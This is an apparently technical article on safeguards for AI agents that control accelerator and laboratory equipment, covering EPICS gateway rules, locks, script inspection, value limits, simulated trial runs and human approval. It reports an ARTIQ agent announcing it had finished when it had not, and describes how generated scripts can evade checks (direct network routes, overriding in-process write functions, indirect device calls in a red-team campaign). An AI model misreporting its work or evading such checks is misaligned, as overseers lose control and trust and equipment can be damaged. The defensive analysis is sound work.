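`AGENT:RUN:ID04` is a PV on the control network that permits the sweep while its value is 1. Operators can set it to 0 from the control room at any time. `TRAPWRITE` marks writes for the log, and the administrator turns on the log with the gateway's `-putlog` option.

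| Request from the sweep container | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the gap of device 7 or the beam size | The gateway returns the value. |
| Set device 4 to 20 mm during an approved run | The gateway forwards the write and logs it. |
| Set device 4 to 20 mm after an operator has withdrawn permission | The gateway refuses the write. |
| Set device 5 to 20 mm (fault 5) | The gateway does not offer this PV, and the script's search times out. |
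| Change `ID04:GAP:SET.DRVH`, the setpoint's upper limit | The search times out, because a pattern must match the whole name. |
| Set `AGENT:RUN:ID04` to 1 | The search times out. |
| Set device 4 to 2 mm (fault 4) | The gateway forwards the write. |
| Run a correct sweep while another experiment needs the beam (fault 6) | The gateway forwards every write unless an operator withdraws permission. |

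In EPICS, a setpoint and its limits are fields of the same record, so an access rule that is slightly too broad can let a script change both. If the administrator had written `ID04:GAP:.*` to save typing, the rule would have allowed the request for `DRVH`, and the script could have raised the limit before sending an out-of-range gap.

The rules only partly solve fault 5. They stop a script that was meant to move device 4 but addresses device 5. However, if the agent misunderstood the request at the start and asked for permission to move device 5, whoever approves that permission may copy the mistake into the rules. The rules don't stop fault 4 because they only control who may write to which PV. The values being written should be checked elsewhere.

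A timeout can also mislead the agent, because "Not found" looks like a network failure and the agent may respond by trying similar names. The execution service should compare the requested name with the gateway's list and return a message such as "This run may not write to ID05:GAP:SET."

The full sweep covers every insertion device in turn. The administrator can list all the setpoints in advance, each with its own permission PV, and have a separate service set one permission PV to 1 at a time. This avoids editing the access files during a run. Evans warns that if the gateway fails to reread its access file, it returns to its default rules instead of keeping the previous ones. After any change, a tester should try a write that the new rules forbid.

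### Why a gateway outlasts the agent's code, and what bypasses it

Osprey replaced its LangGraph pipeline with Claude Code within about a year. A facility that had built its write limits into the old pipeline would have had to rebuild and retest them, but an existing gateway would have needed no change, because a put to `ID05:GAP:SET` arrives in the same form whichever program sends it. Du and colleagues similarly point out that scripts that open their own EPICS connection bypass every check in the agent's tools but still have to go through the gateway.

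In Lightfall, Pandolfi and colleagues instead restrict access only in the application. They route both the on-screen controls and the agent through Ophyd, a Python library that presents motors, detectors and shutters as uniform objects, with no raw EPICS writes. This is good software design and provides one place to apply the login token, but a generated panel can still bypass the restriction if the computer has a direct route to the servers.

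The gateway works only if the agent's code has no direct route to the instrument. Du and colleagues also recommend, for simplicity, running the agent on a computer with direct access to the instrument's control interfaces. Following both recommendations on one machine would let any script bypass the gateway. The agent and the execution service should be on a network that leads to the gateway, and the gateway's machine should have a second network card that connects to the instrument's control network. The people and programs that change the agent's code should have no account on the gateway's machine.

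Even with a gateway in place, many clients on the control network bypass it and connect directly, including operators' screens, feedback programs and old measurement scripts. A coding agent does the same when a physicist starts a copy on a control-room workstation to save time. Generated code would also gain this access if the agent could read a folder containing a login key for such a workstation. To find these routes, a tester can open a shell in each container and on the agent's host and try to reach a known EPICS server by its address.

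### Reading too much

Even a script that only reads values can slow down the computers that control the instrument. At BaBar, so many programs connected directly to the EPICS servers that a server could exceed its limit of 150 open files and connections, and its processor load could reach 100%. The team moved the servers to a private network and put a gateway in front of them, which requested the values and passed copies to the other programs.

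The gateway reduces the load on servers by letting clients share a connection. If 40 people watch the beam current through the gateway, the server that hosts that value maintains only one connection. Evans reports that the main APS gateway handled 10,000 to 30,000 PVs from about 300 servers at the time.

An agent can add load by reading channels in unusual patterns. If a script checks each of the 10,000 channels in the ALS agent's index once, a gateway with default settings keeps those connections open for two hours after the script ends, in case another client needs them. Misspelt names also add load, because the gateway sends out its own search for any name its list allows and continues for up to two minutes. A short list of allowed PVs therefore also protects the servers from bad guesses, all of which the gateway would forward if its list allowed every name.

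Sharing can distort measurements. By default, the gateway can answer a read from its stored copy, which it updates when the server reports a change. For many PVs, the server reports only changes above a set threshold. The sweep reads the beam size five times at each point, and if the beam size varies by less than the threshold, all five readings could be the same stored number. The plot would then show no scatter, which a physicist might mistake for an unusually stable beam. The gateway's `-no_cache` option fetches the current value each time but adds traffic to the server. It makes sense for the sweep gateway, which serves one script and a few PVs.

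### Locks for clients that compete

Access rules don't prevent two permitted clients from moving the same device. If an operator adjusts gap 4 by hand during the sweep, the script records a beam size against the wrong gap, and its next command undoes the operator's change.

Du and colleagues recommend a lock that every program must hold before it changes an instrument. The lock should record its owner and what it covers, expire safely if the owner fails, and allow an operator to revoke it. While one client holds it, the system rejects or queues requests from the others. For the sweep, it could work like this:

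1. The execution service asks a lock service for device 4 on behalf of run 42.
2. If the device is free, the lock service records the run and the user, and sets `AGENT:RUN:ID04` to 1.
3. The execution service renews the lock every ten seconds. The script itself has no access to the lock.
4. When the run ends, the execution service stops the container and then releases the lock.
5. If the renewals stop for 30 seconds, the lock service sets the PV to 0 and alerts an operator.

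The order in step 4 matters because if the service released the lock first, another run could obtain it while the old script was still finishing a five-second wait. The gateway would then allow the old script's next write, because it checks only that the PV is 1. The same thing can happen when a lock expires, so the lock service should not give the device to a new run until someone has confirmed that the old container is gone. The magnets also stay at the last gap they reached when a lock expires, and an operator has to decide whether to move them back.

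A lock at the agent's gateway restricts only the agent. To restrict the control room as well, the administrator can put the same condition on the EPICS server that hosts the setpoint. One rule accepts writes from the gateway while the PV is 1, and another accepts writes from control-room computers while it is 0. An operator who needs the device immediately can set the PV to 0, which blocks the agent's writes and restores manual control. These rules rely on the host names and addresses of machines on the control network, which is reasonable once generated code can no longer connect there directly. They don't cover links between records inside the server or the buttons on a motor controller's front panel.

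Beamlines that use the Bluesky Queue Server already have a partial lock. BAIT MCP, an APS tool server, passes an agent's requests to the Queue Server. Reads run in the background, but writes need the same single slot as plans, so the Queue Server refuses a write during a scan. Du and colleagues point out that the Queue Server can't detect a command typed in a terminal, a second EPICS client, or an operator moving a motor by hand.

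The APS accelerator has no equivalent queue. Some of its control software uses "run-control" PVs to show that a process is changing a piece of hardware, which prevents new automated processes from starting. Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents that try to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues say this hasn't been a practical problem while only a few measurement procedures are allowed to write, but they expect to need explicit arbitration as the number of sessions grows.

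## Checking and approving commands before they are sent

The gateway's rules cover names but not values, so another check has to catch a wrong number such as the 2 mm in fault 4. The possible checks, in the order they would apply to a script, are an inspection of its text, a search of that text for control-system writes, limits on the values, a trial run on simulated equipment, and approval by a person. They catch different mistakes, and some are easier to defeat because they run inside the program they are supposed to restrict.

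### A single write and a script in Osprey

The June 2026 documentation of Osprey follows a request to raise the current in a corrector, a small steering magnet, by 0.5 A:

1. A helper agent looks up the name of the corrector's setpoint PV.
2. The main agent reads the present value, 1.2 A, and calls the write tool with 1.7 A.
3. A hook checks the main switch that allows or blocks writes.
4. A second hook compares 1.7 A with the channel's minimum, maximum and largest permitted step, and checks whether the channel is writable at all.
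5. A third hook shows the operator the PV's name and the new value, and waits for an answer.
6. If the operator agrees, the connector checks the limits again and sends the value.

The operator's prompt in this example shows the new value but not the present one. An operator who doesn't know that the corrector was at 1.2 A can't tell whether 1.7 A is the requested change. A colleague may also move the corrector to 1.5 A before the operator answers, in which case approving 1.7 A raises it by only 0.2 A. Showing the old value in the prompt and reading the channel again after approval would help.

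Hellert, Martino and colleagues write in *Status of Osprey* that approval comes before the limits check and that the operator can modify the proposed action. The limits therefore have to apply to the modified version. It is best to check the limits both before and after approval. The first check saves the operator from reading requests that would fail anyway, and the second covers anything that changed in between.

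A script takes a different route through Osprey:

| Check | Single write | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Main switch | Blocks the write when it is off | Blocks the write when it is off |
| Text inspection | None, since there is no code | Rejects some risky Python constructs |
| Write detection | None, since the call is openly a write | Rejects detected writes in read-only mode |
| Limits | A hook checks the value before approval, and the connector checks it afterwards | A modified EPICS write function checks each value while the script runs |
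| Approval | A hook asks the operator, unless the facility's setting skips it | The agent asks the user before it requests write-enabled mode |

The gap sweep is a script, so it depends on the checks in the right-hand column.

### What the text of a script reveals

Osprey's text scan rejects scripts that start other programs, run a piece of text as code, or choose which module to import while running. Any of these constructs lets a script do things that a reader can't see in its text. The scan runs before the script and in a separate process, so the script can't interfere with it.

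The inspection cannot detect a wrong number, since `2` is as valid in Python as `20`. It also can't catch every forbidden operation, because a general-purpose language offers too many ways to write one. Even when nobody is attacking, an agent whose script fails the inspection will usually rewrite it and try again, as the Lightfall agent did when a hook blocked its renaming, and it may settle on a version that passes only because the inspection misses the forbidden operation. A person should therefore review any script that is refused repeatedly.

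Next, Osprey searches the script's text for control-system writes. According to Osprey's *Human Approval*, the search covers the usual EPICS write calls in Python and Osprey's own write functions. Scripts run in read-only mode by default, but the search can miss a write in an ordinary script. For example, if a script sets a gap by calling a function from the facility's own library, the EPICS call is in the library, not the script. For the search to catch such writes, someone would have to add the function's name to its list of patterns.

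An older reference page, Osprey's *Python Execution*, suggests a good way to handle writes that detection misses. The service ran a script in the write-enabled environment only if it had found a write in the text and the configuration allowed writes. All other scripts ran in the read-only environment, and each environment could be configured to use a separate EPICS gateway. If the read-only environment uses a read-only gateway, a missed write produces an error instead of moving a magnet. Detection then only determines where a script runs, and its mistakes cause delays. The current version still supports separate containers for reading and writing, so a facility can set this up today.

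Without such a gateway, a write that pattern matching misses can also skip other checks. The December 2025 edition of Osprey's *Python Execution* described a setting that required approval only for scripts with detected writes. Under that setting, a script with an undetected write would have run without human review.

### Limits on the value and the step

A limit on the value catches fault 4. A limit on the step size also catches some errors within the permitted range. For example, a sweep from 43 mm down to 14 mm in 30 points has steps of 1 mm. If the gap is at 21 mm and the script doubles the next value, sending 40 mm instead of 20 mm, a step limit of 2 mm blocks the command.

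That step limit would also block the correct sweep if the gap started at 20 mm, because the first move, to 43 mm, is a step of 23 mm. To avoid this, either the script has to approach its starting point gradually or the limit has to be looser. A step limit doesn't catch an error that shifts every value by the same amount. If every gap in the sweep is 5 mm too large, the steps are still 1 mm.

For scripts, Osprey's wrapper enforces the limits by replacing `caput`, the common EPICS write function, with a version that rejects values outside them. A script with a unit mistake calls `caput` as usual and gets an error, so the check works well for fault 4.

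However, the replaced function is in the script's own process. A script can change anything in its own memory, including this function, and can send network messages without calling it. The check therefore works only if the script calls the function and does not change it. Code with an accidental error nearly always meets both conditions, but hostile code may not. Osprey's documentation says that scripts should use Osprey's own write function, which goes through the connector, but this has the same weakness if the connector runs in the script's process.

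The documentation is also unclear about whether the replacement works in containers. It lists the replacement among five layers that apply to executed code, but describes the wrapper only under local execution. If the wrapper is missing in containers, moving scripts from local execution into a container would protect the computer better but leave the magnets less protected. A tester can check this by running a script in the write-enabled container. The script would try to set a simulated gap with a 14 mm minimum to 2 mm, once through `caput` and once through Osprey's own function. The test should use the facility's real configuration, since the older reference page shows that a facility can turn off the limits check.

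The EPICS server is a better place for a limit, because every client's write arrives there. Many setpoint records have their own upper and lower limits. A common type of record replaces a value outside these limits with the nearest permitted one, so if the lower limit is 14 mm, a request for a 2 mm gap becomes 14 mm. This protects the magnets, but the script gets no error and may label the measurement with a gap of 2 mm, so it should read back the actual gap at every point.

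### A trial run on simulated equipment

Suppose a script sweeps magnets through a series of settings, and one setting is outside the allowed range. A limit enforced while the script is running stops the sweep at that setting and leaves the magnets partway through, as a crash does. A trial run on simulated equipment would find the bad setting before the script changes any of the real magnets.

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) required such a trial run before an agent could use the hardware. Their experiment at Duke University holds a charged calcium atom and a charged calcium-containing molecule in an electric trap and controls them with lasers. A control system called ARTIQ times the laser pulses and voltages to the nanosecond. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes new ARTIQ scripts but can connect only to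 a separate program, the safety filter. The filter forwards a tool call only if it has issued an authorisation token for that call. A token from the automatic review can be used only once, for a call with exactly the contents that the filter checked.

For each script the agent submits, the automatic review works as follows:

1. The filter converts the script into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its calls and imports, and rejects it if it contains anything on a list of forbidden constructs.
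2. The filter runs the script on a separate computer in a simulator called dax.sim, which replaces each device with a software model and records every operation, such as a change of frequency, amplitude or voltage.
3. The filter compares each recorded operation with the limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If a value exceeds its limit, the filter blocks the call. If the simulation gives no clear result, the filter blocks the call and refers it to a person.
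5. If everything is within limits, the filter issues the token and stores a fingerprint of the script, so that an identical script can skip the simulation next time.

The execution service checks for a token, issued by a filter, which proves that the exact text of a script was approved. The filter runs under its own unprivileged account, and the agent's connection to it allows only tool calls. No language model takes part in deciding whether to issue a token, so prompt injection doesn't work on the filter.

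Operators issue tokens by hand for actions that could cause irreversible damage and for instruments that the simulator doesn't cover. These tokens can permit several uses, and operators can revoke them. Two devices are off limits. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

The simulator's main weakness is that it can't fully check code that reacts to a measurement. Its model of the light detector always returns zero photons, so if a script acts differently depending on whether the ion glows or stays dark, the recording contains only the dark case. The filter rejects such scripts when it recognises them. Simulating every case quickly becomes impractical because each yes-or-no measurement doubles the number of paths, and 20 measurements give more than a million.

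This kind of review would work for the gap sweep, whose gaps are all fixed before the first measurement, but not for a routine that chose each gap based on the last measured beam size.

### What the ARTIQ agent achieved

On the live experiment, the agent built five calibration stages, from cooling the ions with lasers to measuring how long the calcium ion keeps its quantum state. It received a short prompt and some data about the hardware for each stage. The agent needed no advice from the operator on four of the stages. For the other, which cools the ions' shared vibrations, the operator asked for better statistics and a faster sequence, and the agent shortened the sequence from about 80 to 19 milliseconds. The two vibrations then held an average of 0.20 and 0.45 quanta of energy, close to the lowest possible state.

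The agent also combined ARTIQ with a separate waveform generator to cancel magnetic noise from the 60 Hz power line. Without this correction or any synchronisation to the power line, the signal first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds. With the correction, it lasted about 1.5 milliseconds. The agent needed repeated guidance on this task. It announced several times that it had finished when it had only exhausted one approach, and the operator spotted fitting errors that would have exaggerated the result. The filter could not have caught any of these errors because none involved a forbidden voltage or frequency. Wang and colleagues deliberately limit the filter to protecting hardware and leave the agent and the operator to judge whether an experiment makes sense.

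### 1,932 test scripts

Wang and colleagues then tried to defeat their own filter. They installed it on a second ARTIQ system at the University of Maryland, with live control hardware but no signals from trapped ions. They tested the filter with 1,932 scripts and ran about 250 more tests on its internal interfaces.

Of these scripts, 631 were ordinary calibrations that the filter should approve, and it approved all of them. If they were a random sample of what agents write, the false alarm rate would be below about 0.5%. But people and a language model wrote them for the test, and over a long period of normal use, agents may write code that the filter handles less well.

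The remaining 1,301 scripts tested the filter's protection. The filter rejected every script that directly commanded a value beyond a configured limit, including those in which a loop gradually pushed the value past the limit. In the further tests, attempts to use a token twice, transfer an approval to a changed script, or erase the log all failed.

*Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory QLab, states that the filter correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. This is true only if the filter's task is defined narrowly. Wang and colleagues also report scripts that the filter approved, which they divide into cases that the operator should prevent and gaps in the filter itself.

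The operator is responsible for setting the right limits, including limits on combinations, such as the total power of several lasers that feed one beam. The operator must also consider settings left over from an earlier run, because the filter examines only what the current script commands. Stored approvals remain valid after a limit changes. If the ALS used this system and raised a minimum gap from 14 to 16 mm, a sweep that the filter had already approved could still go down to 14 mm until someone deleted the stored approval. Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because they change limits often and repeating simulations takes time. An accelerator that rarely changes its limits could delete all stored approvals after every change.

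Wang and colleagues list three gaps that remain open:

- The inspection of the text can't recognise every form of a forbidden operation.
- The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the device drivers, so a script may do something on the hardware that the recording doesn't show.
- A separate tool for examining files can run a script before the filter has reviewed it.

They plan to close the last gap and improve the simulator. They also propose replacing the text inspection's list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones. In their data, all the legitimate calibrations called devices directly by name, while every evasion that got through called them indirectly. Permitting only direct calls would have blocked those evasions and let all the calibrations through, but it would also reject harmless scripts written in an unfamiliar style.

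The description of the filter is inconsistent about devices that the operator hasn't listed. In the account of the design, the filter blocks a script that uses such a device and refers it to a person, but in the campaign results, unlisted channels are out of scope and allowed to pass. A laboratory that adopts the filter should submit a script with an unlisted device to check whether the filter blocks it.

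Extending this protection to another control system requires a comparable simulator, which Wang and colleagues consider the main engineering task. For the gap sweep, a simple simulator would provide much of the protection. A simulated EPICS server with the same PV names could accept and record the script's writes, and a separate program could compare the record with the limits. Osprey scripts can already run with a mock connector, but the documented safety checks don't include a trial run. The trial container must have no route to the real EPICS servers, because a wrong setting could otherwise send the script's writes to the live equipment.

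### Interfaces that accept less than a script

All these checks are difficult because a Python script can do almost anything. A laboratory can avoid much of this difficulty by having the agent submit something simpler than a script.

dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, give an electron-microscope agent 30 tools. Each tool has a schema, a definition of its permitted arguments with their types and ranges. The stage can tilt by at most 80 degrees in either direction, for example, and an exposure can last from a thousandth of a second to 60 seconds. A server checks every call against the schema before it contacts the microscope's software. If the agent asks for a tilt of 95 degrees, it gets an error that names the argument and the limit, and it can correct the call.

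This check runs outside the agent and does not depend on how the agent phrased the request. Dos Reis and Dravid call the result "bounded execution" and explicitly do not call it safety, because a tilt within the range can still be wrong for a particular sample. All 120 tests that did not use a language model passed. Of the 15 tests that used one, 12 to 15 passed, depending on the run. They ran every test on a simulator, so performance on a real microscope is still unknown.

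The Bluesky Queue Server, which ALS beamline 5.3.1 uses, accepts the name of an experiment plan and its parameters. Staff write the plans and specify which plans and devices each group of users may use. The server checks each submission against these permissions and the plan's definition before adding it to the queue. The server also lets users upload new Python scripts. The agent's account must not have access to this function, because the agent could use it to submit arbitrary code.

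The interface for atomic layer deposition, which Yanguas-Gil reviews, is even narrower. The agent can reach the LabVIEW program that runs the reactor only through a small set of Python functions. The model returns structured text that specifies the gas channels and the number of cycles, and the software translates it into a function call. A format check can reject a malformed answer, but a correctly formatted one that names the wrong gas would still pass. Models sometimes made this mistake when a request named only the product.

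These three interfaces check each request mostly by itself. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes also checking it against the current state of the laboratory. The agent writes a declarative specification of the steps and their parameters, without device-specific code. A compiler checks the ranges, step order and device capabilities, then translates the specification into device commands. Before each step, the software consults a central record of the laboratory. For example, it heats a block to 80 °C only if the heater is free, the temperature is within its safe range, and its calibration is valid. A fixed schema can't do this, because a request that was safe earlier may be unsafe once someone else starts using the heater.

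Yang and colleagues applied the design to a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan and ran a real conductivity experiment from start to finish. The protection is only as good as the central record. For example, they note that a centrifuge's hazard depends on what is in the rotor and whether the rotor is sealed. The centrifuge's software normally has neither piece of information, so a person or another sensor has to add both to the record.

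The gap sweep shows how much flexibility each interface gives up:

| Interface | What the agent can no longer do | Could it run a task like the gap sweep? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-bound tools | Anything for which no tool exists | Yes, but with 60 separate calls per device and timing that depends on the model, unless staff add a sweep tool |
| Bluesky Queue Server | Invent new measurement logic | Largely, with a general scan plan; the five-second wait and the five readings at each point need a plan that offers them |
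| Atomic layer deposition interface | Anything outside the format for growing films | No; an unusual sequence of valve openings would need a new function |
| Experiment-as-Code | Use devices or steps that nobody has described in the common format | Yes, once someone has described the insertion devices and the beam-size measurement |

Limiting an agent to reviewed scan plans sacrifices little flexibility when a measurement has a fixed list of points. A well-designed plan with a few parameters covers many different sweeps, and staff need to review it only once. The limit is more restrictive for fault-finding, but that mostly involves reading and analysing data, so a facility can let the agent run its own code in a container that can't write to the equipment. Allowing that code to write to the equipment is worth the extra risk only for the few tasks that need both new logic and equipment control.

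### What one approval covers

An operator who approves the gap sweep approves 60 setpoints per insertion device with one click. The whole measurement took about an hour and each device takes at least six minutes, so the measurement covered at most ten devices. A single approval of the complete script would cover up to 600 commands.

Asking the operator to approve each command separately would be worse. At ten seconds each, 600 approvals would take 100 minutes, longer than the measurement itself. Nearly all the commands should be approved, and after a few dozen most people would stop reading them.

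A better approach is to have the operator approve a summary of what the script will do and to have software enforce it. The summary should come from a trial run, because the agent's own description may contain the same misunderstanding as its script. For device 4 it could look like this:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Setpoint | `ID04:GAP:SET`, insertion device 4 |
| Number of writes | 60 |
| Smallest and largest gap | 14 mm and 43 mm |
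| Largest step | 23 mm at the start, then 1 mm |
| Shortest wait between moves | 5 s |
| Gap before and after | 20 mm before, 43 mm after |

An operator can read this in less than a minute. The last row shows that the script leaves the magnets at 43 mm instead of the 20 mm where they started, which is easy to miss in the code. This happens because the user asked for a sweep from the largest gap to the smallest and back. The operator can ask for one more move or accept the result. The execution service should then stop the script if it tries to make a sixty-first write or set a gap outside the approved range.

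The approval also has to come from a part of the system that the agent doesn't control. In the January 2026 edition of Osprey's *Python Execution*, the service paused a script for human review before running it. But according to the June documentation, there is "no separate approval API" for scripts, and the agent asks the user before it requests write-enabled mode. If nothing else enforces approval, a confused or hijacked agent can skip asking the user.

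A facility should set Osprey's approval hook, which runs outside the model, to require approval every time the agent calls either of the two tools that run Python. It should then test the hook by telling the agent to run a harmless write-enabled script without asking for approval. One of these tools runs a file already on disk, so the agent's call contains only the file's path. The operator needs to see the file's contents, and the service should refuse to run the file if it has changed since the approval.

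These projects provide little evidence of how well people review such requests. Hellert, Martino and colleagues state that every write in the gap sweep passed through the safety checks, but they don't say how many scripts operators rejected or corrected. The individual cases are mixed. The ARTIQ operator noticed the misleading fits by looking at results, whereas the scientist who used Lightfall could have read the proposed code but corrected a wrong device only later. A facility can collect better evidence with little effort by recording every rejection and correction, along with every mistake found after approval.

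## Handling harmful commands that every software check permits

The gap sweep can cause harm even if an operator has approved it, the gateway allows all its writes, and every gap lies between 14 and 43 mm. Most of these checks evaluate one command at a time, but whether a command is safe often depends on earlier commands, the actual state of the equipment, and what other people are doing.

### Valid commands in the wrong circumstances

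A command with a correct address can still reach the wrong target. In fault 5, the script moves the neighbouring insertion device. A liquid-handling robot can make a similar mistake without any error in its program. It finds each sample by its position on a plate, which often has 96 small wells in 8 rows and 12 columns. If someone loads the plate the wrong way round, the robot goes to the corner where well A1 should be and draws from H12, but the coordinates are valid and the software reports success.

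The order of commands matters too. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for laboratories run by AI systems, breaks a pipetting operation into six motions. The pipette moves along the x-axis, then the y-axis, then down into the well, and withdraws in the reverse order. If a script withdraws the pipette along the x-axis first, it drags the tip into the side of the well, even though each axis stays within its range for a correct transfer.

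Some commands aren't safe to repeat. Setting a gap to 20 mm twice leaves it at 20 mm, but dispensing 10 microlitres twice puts 20 in the well. If the instrument's reply gets lost, the command may or may not have been carried out, so the script should read the instrument's state before trying again. Repetition can also do damage slowly. Each X-ray exposure harms a protein crystal a little, so a hundred permitted exposures of one spot may destroy it. A limit on the total would prevent this, like the maximum number of injections in Liu and colleagues' campaigns.

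Software can calculate correctly from outdated information and still get the wrong result. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines* warn of this problem in the company's own liquid-handling software, which uses a well's starting volume to calculate how much liquid to mix. Once the robot has drawn from the well, the calculated volume may exceed what is left, and mixing can introduce bubbles.

Another user, which may be a program, can also make a safe command harmful, as in fault 6. Many synchrotrons run a feedback system that continually adjusts the steering magnets to hold the beam in place. If an agent changes one magnet to measure the beam's response, the feedback counteracts the change, and the plot shows almost no response. An agent's commands can also conflict with each other, because some models call several tools at once. Du and colleagues therefore want the agent's software to reject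 commands to a busy instrument, even where the control system already does so.

### A retry that made the fault worse

In August 2026, the biotechnology company Genentech published an account of an agent that made a physical fault worse by repeating a reasonable command. Researchers had asked Claude to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin. They were automating a standard measurement of protein concentration with a liquid-handling robot, a robotic arm and an optical plate reader.

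The agent recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or misjudged a liquid level. The protein solution then formed bubbles, which distort the volume drawn and upset the level sensors. The agent tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more bubbles. The researchers told it that the cause was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. It followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to reusable instructions for later runs. The speeds it settled on, about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein, looked reasonable to Genentech's automation experts.

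Anthropic's announcement confirms that researchers had to guide Claude to recognise foaming errors as physical failures rather than software bugs. The report of a retry in the same well comes from two retellings of Genentech's account: noze's *Model Hardware Standard* and elmerdata.ai's blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, which its author drafted with AI assistance. Neither gives the number of retries, so the case shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

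Retrying is often the right response to a failed tip pickup, which may be why the agent also retried when it encountered bubbles. The software that runs the robot can distinguish these errors for the agent if staff specify, for each error code, whether a retry is allowed, how many times, and whether it needs a fresh well. The message to the agent could then be "Bubbles detected. Do not mix this well again." Another partner in the same programme, Tetsuwan Scientific, used a camera to detect bubbles in a reagent, and its system then prompted a person to carry the material to a centrifuge.

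### What remains after the program stops

Killing a container ends its processes but doesn't stop the equipment. The motor controller has already received the gap sweep's last command and may still be moving the magnets. Halting them takes a separate stop command, which the example gateway rules don't let the sweep container send. An operator or a separate service needs its own way to send it.

`podman stop` may not stop the script immediately. It first sends a termination signal, then kills the container if it is still running ten seconds later. Linux ignores that signal for a container's first process unless the program has a handler for it, and an ordinary Python script doesn't. A sweep started directly as `python /in/script.py` could therefore send one or two more gap commands after someone tried to stop it. The final kill also prevents any clean-up code in the script from running.

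Some equipment keeps applying the last setting it received. If a script heats a sample to 300 °C and crashes before it switches the heater off, the temperature controller keeps it at 300 °C until someone intervenes. Other changes are hard to reverse. A script that lets air into a vacuum chamber can close the valve again, but pumping the air out may take hours or days, and a sensitive surface may already have oxidised.

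Restoring a setting doesn't always restore the equipment's previous state. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes this problem with the lasers in the company's quantum computers. A disturbance can push a laser from one stable frequency to another. Turning the control back to its previous position leaves the laser at the wrong frequency, where it looks correctly locked. Recovery requires moving the control well past its old position, easing it back, and checking the result against an absolute wavelength reference. An "undo" function that saved and restored settings would report success with the laser still at the wrong frequency.

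Stopping a program halfway can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose a program slowly adds a reagent to a stirred, cooled reactor. If stopping the program halts the stirrer but not the pump, unreacted material collects, and restarting the stirrer can make that material react and release its heat all at once. A pipette that stops inside a well will hit the wall if the next program begins with a sideways move.

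Every script that writes to equipment needs a plan for stopping at each step. The plan can be to hold position, finish the current step, or go to a safe state in a set order. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA and asks the researcher whether to stop it. If the researcher says yes, the system halts the reaction and sets the instrument to hold at 4 °C, according to elmerdata.ai. A small, reviewed program outside the container should carry out the plan, because the generated script may have stopped running or may have caused the problem.

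### Safe-SDL's remedies

A model can write commands in the correct form without accounting for their physical effects. *Safe-SDL* calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and proposes three mechanisms to close it.

The laboratory first defines its safe conditions mathematically. A list of numbers *x* describes the laboratory's state, including temperatures, positions and stocks of material, and each condition has the form *c*(*x*) ≤ 0. For the insertion device, the condition would be 14 − *g* ≤ 0, where *g* is the gap in millimetres. Conditions can also rule out combinations, such as two chemicals that must not meet. The paper calls the set of permitted states an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars.

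A control barrier function then keeps moving equipment inside that region. For the gap, let *h* = *g* − 14, the distance to the limit, and let *u* be the speed at which the gap changes, negative when it closes. The controller allows only speeds for which

*u* ≥ −γ*h*,

where the designers choose the constant γ. With γ = 0.5 per second, the gap may close at up to 3 mm per second when it is 20 mm wide, at 1 mm per second when it is 16 mm wide, and not at all at 14 mm. If the agent requests a closing speed of 2 mm per second at 16 mm, the controller uses 1 mm per second, the permitted speed closest to the request.

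This can stop the magnets from closing too far, as long as the position sensor is accurate and the motor responds as the model assumes. But it also changes the measurement. On the sweep's last step down, from 15 to 14 mm, the gap would still be at least 0.08 mm too wide after the five-second wait. The script has to record the actual gap, or the safety mechanism will introduce an error into the plot.

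The third mechanism, CRUTD, treats a physical operation like a database transaction:

1. Create a request and log it.
2. Read the current state and lock the equipment.
3. Undergo a simulation of the whole change, including the states in between.
4. Test the simulated states against the safety conditions.
5. Do the operation while sensors watch for departures from the prediction.

The system then confirms that the equipment reached the intended state and releases the lock. The lock deals with competing programs, the fresh reading with stale information, and the simulation with commands in an unsafe order. The approach is weakest after a failure, when the paper calls for "appropriate rollback". Rolling back a database only requires restoring old values, but many laboratory operations, such as mixing two liquids, can't be reversed that way. Rollback then requires a new physical procedure, which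 has its own risks.

In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, a model proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the model switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or report how many times the check succeeded or failed. It also cites benchmarks in which language models miss laboratory hazards. Those results are a good reason to put checks outside the model, but they don't measure how well these checks work. The paper proposes useful measures, including the incident rate and the share of safe operations wrongly refused, but reports none of them for its case studies.

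Its claim that several independent layers would have to fail before harm occurs is also too strong, because the simulation, the safety test and the barrier function can all depend on the same sensor. In one chemistry incident described in the paper, mass spectrometry couldn't distinguish the intended product from a by-product of the same mass, so the system continued with the wrong material and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second measuring method, since another software check on the same data could not have caught the error.

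### What the Model Hardware Standard enforces

The Genentech trial used the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), Anthropic's shared specification for laboratory devices. An MHS driver is a program that stands between the agent and a device and offers simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Users add facts that code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm, by writing them in ordinary language or answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what users can adjust, and its safety limits.

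According to QuEra, MHS enforces the device's declared limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. At the Janelia research campus, such a limit keeps an agent from bleaching a sample with too much laser power. A limit at the hardware interface is better than one inside the generated script, because the script can change its own limits.

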